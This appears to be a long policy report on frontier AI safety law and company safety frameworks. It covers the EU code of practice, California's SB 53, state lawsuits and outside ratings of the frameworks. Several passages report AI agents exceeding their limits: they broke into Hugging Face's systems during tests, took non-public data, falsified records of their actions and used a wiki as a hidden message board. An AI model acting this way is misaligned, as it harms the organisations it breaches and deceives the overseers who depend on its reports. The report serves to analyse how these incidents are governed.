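For each risk, staff describe how the harm could happen, test the model, and collect other evidence, such as research and records of past incidents. They then estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Estimating likelihood is one of the code's larger demands because most company frameworks leave it out, although a developer may give its estimate in words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the new laws, reports that OpenAI estimates probability and severity for three of the four risks. The company is still working out how to assess the fourth, manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

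Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines risk tiers in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and leaves a safety margin because tests can miss abilities. Suppose a developer would accept a model that solves up to 70% of a set of hacking tasks, but believes outsiders could get ten points more out of it than its own testers did. It should then accept only models that score 60% or less in its own tests. The developer chooses both the 70% limit and the margin, and the code sets no minimum for the margin.

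A signatory to the code may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold the model back. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause, but it had already signed the code, so it is still committed to a similar rule in Europe. However, Anthropic itself first judges whether the risks are acceptable.

The safeguards are familiar measures such as filtering training data, monitoring use and opening access in stages. The developer must also protect unreleased model weights from outside attackers and its own staff.

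The developer then explains its decision to the Commission's AI Office in a model report, normally by the time it releases the model in the EU. The report must justify accepting the risk and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. This does not apply to a model that has not materially changed, will be replaced by a stronger one within a month, or counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The public may see only a summary of the report.

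Independent evaluators must test the model as well. The code exempts models that are similarly safe to one already assessed, and developers that have searched properly and found nobody qualified. In its framework, OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which is weaker than the code's general rule.

After release, the deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

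The code covers development, but it works best for models that reach the European market, because the model report is due at release. OpenAI applies its process to models it deploys externally, and to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might evade oversight. In July, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model that was being tested.

### Who signed, and what Meta's refusal changes

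Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories to the EU code of practice, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey Article 55. Signing would have given it a ready-made way to show compliance. Instead, it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. It also avoided the code's specific deadlines and its rule on outside evaluators. The Commission will therefore have to decide at some point whether a developer can comply with Article 55 while doing less than the code requires. If so, the companies that signed have taken on extra work for little in return.

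### The AI Office's first four months

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes its powers. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or have others test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering a measure, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

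The EU has few staff to enforce the AI Act. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports them, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The Commission has not named the recipients of the first set, although Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the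 most advanced models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative before August and now expects companies to have their documents ready.

The Commission also received an incident report from OpenAI, whose agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and the Commission confirmed two days later that it had received the report. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when OpenAI had filed it. The date matters because Article 55 requires reporting without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6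 Astra. The next day Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for the developers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case.

The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers by early December, which is not surprising after four months. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years, and wanted regulators to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Political pressure works against such enforcement. When Brussels announced an €890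 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences.

The AI Office has also opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. This could be important because the office has only 36 evaluators and will often depend on insiders to learn what happened in a training run.

### California's SB 53

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and in September 2025 he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, explains that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules,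 while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose it, so that later laws can be based on better evidence.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

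The main duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the dangers that La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out on its own; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

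Each large developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how it uses national and international standards, sets its thresholds and chooses safeguards. It must review the framework every year and publish any major change within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a large developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

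National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek it. Employees who assess the risks of advanced models can sue if their employer retaliates against them for raising a concern.

### A developer that meets only one test

Suppose a start-up trains a model with one trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying these two figures by six:

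6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶

The start-up is therefore a frontier developer, but not a large one, because it earned only $80 million last year. An established company with $2 billion in revenue has trained no model with more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so it meets only the revenue test.

| Duty under SB 53 | Start-up (compute only) | Established company (revenue only) | Developer that meets both tests |
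|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publish a framework and follow it | No | No | Yes |
| Send regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Yes |
| Face fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | No | Yes |

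The start-up has to report an incident, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. If a corporation with $10 billion in revenue bought the start-up, their combined revenue would count and all the duties would apply. The established company has no duties under California's SB 53, although its model would be above the EU's threshold if the company offered it there.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. An established company's model could be better at hacking than a start-up's model trained with the same amount of compute. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the law's definitions directly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final version instead has the state's technology department recommend changes to the legislature,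 which will be slower.

### The incidents that SB 53 missed

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers theft of model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls.

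OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July and falsified records of what they had done. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California found the break-in did not meet the threshold for reporting. Nobody had died or been injured, and the Californian broadcaster KQED explains that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion makes some sense, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a developer that had to report every instance would have a reason to test less. But that argument no longer applies once a model leaves the test and enters someone else's computers.

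In August OpenAI asked California to close this gap by amending the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could break through a third party's security and expose confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had opposed the law. By August OpenAI was already building such monitoring, so the amendment would mostly have imposed costs on rivals that were not. It would still have covered the July attack, which is a good argument for it whatever OpenAI's motives were.

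### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's model. Developers must report the safety incidents it covers within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates a state office to oversee the large developers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois makes the bigger change with SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had criticised California for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which left the state dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Annual audits provide a way to verify it. But Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits, so an auditor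 may have little to say about a framework that is easy to comply with.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many large developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would give three states much of the influence of a national legislature. But KPMG (2026) warns that an executive order or the White House's national policy framework could override some state AI laws or lead to challenges against them. Bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits and incident reports nationally, but none has become law.

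### One text for the law, another for the company

OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded to these laws by writing a second document and keeping their older framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU code. Its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that OpenAI says go beyond the legal requirements.

| | Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's own standard) | Frontier Governance Framework (for the law) |
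|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control, including self-improvement |
| Highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No separate rule on halting; no deployment until the remaining risk is acceptable |
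| If a rival releases an unprotected model | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under conditions | No such clause |

OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is broader than its Preparedness Framework in several ways. It covers persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework, because the EU code includes it as harmful manipulation. It also covers far smaller harms. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but too small to fall under the Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI's strictest promise, to halt development at the Critical level, appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

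The *Frontier Governance Framework* also assigns legal responsibility to OpenAI OpCo LLC for compliance in California and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release, so it is not fully independent of that document.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it considers good practice, even where that differs from the law. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which have no threshold of their own in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which was part of the voluntary policy.

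A company can have legitimate reasons for this arrangement. It may want to try new methods without risking a fine each time one fails, and statutory definitions may not suit researchers. But the arrangement has made it harder for outsiders to tell which promises a regulator can enforce.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, using laws older and more general than SB 53. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second claim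 is public nuisance, which California law defines as harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

The complaint includes details that were not widely known in July. OpenAI told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although these were not 80 confirmed attacks. The state alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The office also says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

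The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

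OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered outsiders' systems. That may be a reason for California to look at those companies too, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

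No court has ruled on the claims. The nuisance claim looks harder to win, because the state has to show that attacks on particular organisations harmed or endangered the wider public. The deception claim depends on whether what OpenAI told people matched what it did. If that claim succeeds, a company's voluntary promises will carry legal risk even when the company leaves them out of its SB 53 framework.

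### Other lawsuits, and the attempt to stop development

Four days before California sued, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund asked the same court for a much broader order. It would stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits, like California, rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and that they cite statements by the companies' leaders that AI could destroy civilisation.

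The nonprofits also say that dealing with harms from AI took resources away from their other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They probably need this argument because private plaintiffs under the law must show that they lost money or property themselves. A judge may hesitate to halt an entire industry under a law on business practices when the state legislature has considered the same risks and chosen to require disclosure instead. The suit could still succeed in a smaller way if it forces the companies to hand over internal documents.

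Other states have concentrated on harm to users, but some of them also want limits on development. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's effects on children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request is pending. In October eight more states sued OpenAI over similar harms. They want an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

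### Whether binding promises become smaller ones

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its safety framework, but it lets the developer write the framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise promising as little as possible. A company that commits to testing its models every month could be fined for missing a month, while it is hard to see how a company that commits to testing them "as appropriate" could ever break the rule.

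OpenAI's two documents fit this prediction. The promise to halt development is in the voluntary one, while the legal one uses softer phrases, such as outside input "as available and appropriate". Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is weaker evidence. It came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic gave a different reason and had already put its legal commitments in a separate text.

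Supporters of these laws respond that SB 53 prescribes the topics a framework must cover, so a company cannot promise nothing, and requires the company to publish major changes, so it cannot quietly weaken its framework. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The new laws also made OpenAI and Anthropic cover risks that their own frameworks had left out. Supporters add that voluntary promises were never as valuable as they seemed, because a company could withdraw them whenever they became inconvenient.

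A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. A developer therefore has little financial reason to remove the commitments from its framework, or to keep those that are expensive. In Europe, the maximum fine for a company with €50 billion in turnover would be €1.5 billion, which is enough to influence both what it promises and what it does.

Vague wording protects a company much less in Europe, because the AI Office can decide that a vague framework fails to meet Article 55 and order the company to do more. SB 53 gives nobody in California that power. The temptation to promise less is therefore mainly a problem under laws that hold a company to its own framework without setting minimum requirements. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring during training and evaluation would add one minimum requirement to SB 53, and a company could not avoid it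 by rewriting its framework.

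## Outside assessments of the companies' frameworks

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so the law's strength is limited by what developers promise in those frameworks. Two nonprofits have assessed them. SaferAI, which rates only the text of the frameworks, gave its highest score, 34%, to Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used a panel of experts, who also considered what companies do and disclose, and gave none of them more than a C+. Both assessments are good at finding particular weaknesses, but their overall grades are much poorer evidence of how likely a company's models are to cause harm.

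### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, rated the same twelve frameworks that METR compared. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, and each group counts for a quarter of the total:

- **Identification:** how the company finds risks, including unfamiliar ones, and works out how they could lead to harm.
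- **Analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it accepts, and how it turns that limit into measurable thresholds.
- **Treatment:** its safeguards, the evidence that they work, and its monitoring.
- **Governance:** who decides, who can challenge the decision, who checks, and what the public learns.

For each criterion, a researcher chose one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework does not mention the subject. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may"). Two other researchers then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

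One criterion asks whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area of danger. xAI's framework describes the misuse it wants to prevent as events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It has no equivalent for loss of control, so it scored 50%. That score feeds into xAI's total in four steps:

1. Two related criteria ask for the limit to include probabilities. xAI scored zero on both, so its average for the three is 16.7%.
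2. That average makes up 80% of the mark for setting a limit. The other 20% depends on how the company chose the limit, and xAI scored zero there too. The result is 0.8 × 16.7 = 13.3%.
3. Setting a limit makes up 35% of analysis and evaluation. Putting it into practice makes up the other 65%, and xAI scored 25% on that. The group score is 0.35 × 13.3 + 0.65 × 25 = 21%.
4. xAI scored 22%, 5% and 16% in the other three groups, so its total is (22 + 21 + 5 + 16) ÷ 4 = 16%.

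### The twelve scores

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
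| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best existing practice | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The companies did slightly better on treatment and governance than on identification or on analysis and evaluation. Identification has the lowest median, but the researchers call analysis and evaluation the weakest area, and copying the best existing practice would help least there. Like the Oxford comparison with ISO standards, the study found that companies do not say what probability of harm they would accept or how they would discover new kinds of risk.

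The last row shows what a company would score if it matched the best framework on every criterion. The paper's abstract gives this total as 51%, apparently because the paper's summary uses OpenAI's score of 28% as the maximum for analysis and evaluation. The detailed results give 39% for that group of criteria and 54% overall, which is three times the median.

Companies that are not at the frontier often have the best practices. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a management committee for AI risk and promises annual outside audits. Naver promises to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. Amazon describes its security in the most detail. Companies outside the five leading developers hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

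Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gaps have different causes. AI companies could improve their governance by copying banks and nuclear operators, which have long had risk committees and internal auditors. For risk analysis, some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. Missing methods would be a fair defence of low scores in analysis, but they would not explain why seven of the twelve frameworks give internal auditors no role.

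### How versions and weights affect the ranking

The paper rates Anthropic's version 2.2, Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and Meta's 2025 framework, all of which the companies have since replaced. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the paper's scores apply to the older documents. Anthropic's score of 34%, for example, includes credit for the promise to pause that the company withdrew in February.

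That promise has little effect on the total, because the criterion on halting development counts for only 3.25% of it. Anthropic scored 50% on that criterion. A score of zero, with nothing else changed, would lower its total by about 1.6 points and probably put it just behind OpenAI. Someone who thinks a developer's willingness to stop matters most would need different weights.

The scores for this criterion also depend heavily on judgement. OpenAI received 50% for its rule that it must halt development at the Critical level. xAI received the same score for writing that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, which the researchers themselves call heavily hedged. They acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about individual scores, and they publish their reasons for all 780 (65 criteria for each of twelve companies). They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework,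 which came third.

Comparing versions of a framework can be more informative than the totals. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, and gave a doubling of the pace as its example of dangerously fast AI research. Version 3.0 removed the names and the figure, and added the clause that lets Google take competitors' models into account. Google did not explain these changes, whereas Anthropic published a long defence of its own retreat.

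### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader assessment. Its summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale from zero (F) to 4.0 (A).

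The winter scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- |
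| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. It improved in four areas, including its framework, which the reviewers praised for its threat modeling. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It did worse in four areas and, for the first time since the index began, did not answer the survey. OpenAI's score dropped by only 0.03 points, which lowered its grade, though one part of the index still lists the grade as a C+.

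DeepSeek and Mistral failed largely because they published so little to assess. Neither has published a framework or answered the survey, and both did badly on safety benchmarks. The reviewers also found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. Mistral has signed the EU code, which requires it to give a framework to the AI Office, so regulators may be able to read a framework that Mistral has not published.

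Even the leading companies had serious gaps. None of the nine companies assessed had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model could help people cause harm, and almost none had obtained an independent review of its safety evaluations. The panel also criticised the industry's growing military work.

Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- in the same half-year that the company dropped its promise to pause, the most demanding in its framework. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening their commitments to pause, yet Meta's framework grade rose too. Anthropic and Meta had both published more detailed frameworks, and the reviewers valued the detail.

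### Why xAI's framework scored badly

xAI's framework dates from August 2025 and covers two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Its best part identifies five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which xAI restricts its models' help. Stelling and colleagues say that no other company has published such a risk model in its framework. xAI also sets numerical limits for some of its tests, which most companies avoid. These strengths help explain why it scored above the median on identification and on analysis.

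The framework is much weaker on treatment, where xAI scored 5%, the lowest of the twelve. It mentions "appropriate information security standards" without describing them. It also lists safety training, filters and instructions to the model, but does not connect them to its test limits. If a new model exceeded the limit on a biology test, staff would not know from the framework which safeguard to add, whether to delay the release, or who should decide. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers therefore considered the limits "effectively non-binding".

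xAI had promised more in its draft of February 2025. The draft committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. The final version drops the first commitment and says that xAI "may" notify law enforcement. xAI also removed capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, the model it released in July 2025, had already exceeded them in cyber tests. The timing is suspicious, although it does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds for that reason.

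The panel based xAI's failing overall grade partly on matters outside the framework. Reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok chatbot to generate large numbers of sexual images of children and to undress real people in photographs.

### Text, practice and risk

SaferAI scores companies on what their published frameworks say. Its researchers chose this because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a system card describes one model at one time. As a result, a company loses no points for breaking its commitments, and a company with good unpublished procedures can score badly. xAI scored 75% for promising to tell the public about its risks, even though it released Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share its test results.

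The index covers written promises, disclosed practice and some results, so it can disagree with SaferAI's assessment. SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Google's framework is full of discretionary phrases, but the index rates Google well above Meta because it also counts research, testing and transparency. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for the whistleblower protection its framework promises, while the index's panel gave the company an F for governance. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy.

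Neither assessment measures how likely a company is to cause serious harm. After June, the index's four highest-ranked companies all confirmed that their models had entered outsiders' computer systems during tests, too late for the reviewers to take this into account.

These incidents show that a highly ranked company can still have a serious failure of control. Part of the reason is that both assessments give companies credit for testing dangerous abilities thoroughly, but neither has a separate criterion for keeping the model isolated during the test. The index rated OpenAI's risk assessment the best of all nine companies, yet the attack on Hugging Face began during one of OpenAI's tests. The incidents do not show that lower-ranked companies are safer, because the leaders have stronger models, test them more and publish more about their failures, and a company with little monitoring might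 never notice a break-in.

The detailed findings proved more useful than the grades. Days before that attack, the index warned that companies were neglecting the risks of using models internally, and urged OpenAI to assess those risks before using models widely inside the company. SaferAI had found that safeguards against loss of control were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%.

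### The risks that frameworks leave out

One of the index's reviewers objected to the frameworks' "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and to companies' failure to discuss how they choose which risks to cover. The reviewer considered this out of touch with the harms AI already causes, including deaths. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. The institute also lists harms that are harder to trace to a particular product, such as damage to education, loss of independent thinking and concentration of power.

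Developers deliberately leave most risks to policies other than these frameworks, because they can learn from frequent harms but may get no second chance after a catastrophe. Meta's criteria, much like OpenAI's, limit its framework to catastrophic outcomes that are immediate or irreparable.

Such criteria can miss deaths that occur one at a time. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and contributes to one extra death a year for every ten million of them. That would be 100 deaths a year, twice the number in California's definition of a catastrophe, but no single incident would reach the threshold. The developer could learn from these deaths only if it found out about them and recognised the pattern.

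The developers' argument is reasonable for harms that produce clear cases, if the other policies are as specific as the framework and someone checks them. It is weaker for slow changes, such as people losing the habit of thinking for themselves, because there may be no identifiable case to learn from. Cohere takes the opposite view of which risks are speculative. It leaves out models that act or copy themselves autonomously because it considers research on those dangers immature.

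SaferAI's scoring does little to correct the imbalance. Its main list of risks for chatbots covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and loss of control through automated AI research. A framework could score very well on that criterion without mentioning suicide or education. Current harms make up one sixth of the index's overall score, but the institute concedes that the index probably understates them because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents.

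### Objections to the index

Mistral objected to its grade in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), arguing that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's protections through further training, which a developer can hardly do after publishing the weights. But open weights don't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or answering a survey. Meta published its first framework when it was best known for open models.

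Axios also cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of the panel share its concerns. These views probably make the grades harsher, especially for existential safety, where six of the nine companies failed. They also affect what the index counts. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with that policy.

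The panel's outlook is less likely to explain the ranking, since SaferAI, using a different method, also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest. But readers can't test this properly because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which hides how far the experts disagreed and whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's grade.

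## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The largest dispute so far over a government's use of a frontier model was about a usage policy and a contract rather than a safety framework. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A court in California struck down one designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, so Pentagon contractors still may not use Claude in their work for the department. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may stop buying from Anthropic.

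### What Anthropic sold, and what it could see

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of partners such as the data-analysis company Palantir. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks.

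Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave ordinary customers. Its usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), it also allowed weapons development. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

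The Responsible Scaling Policy contained neither limit. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, not what customers use it for. Anthropic rewrote the policy in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, so the rewrite is easy to confuse with the dispute.

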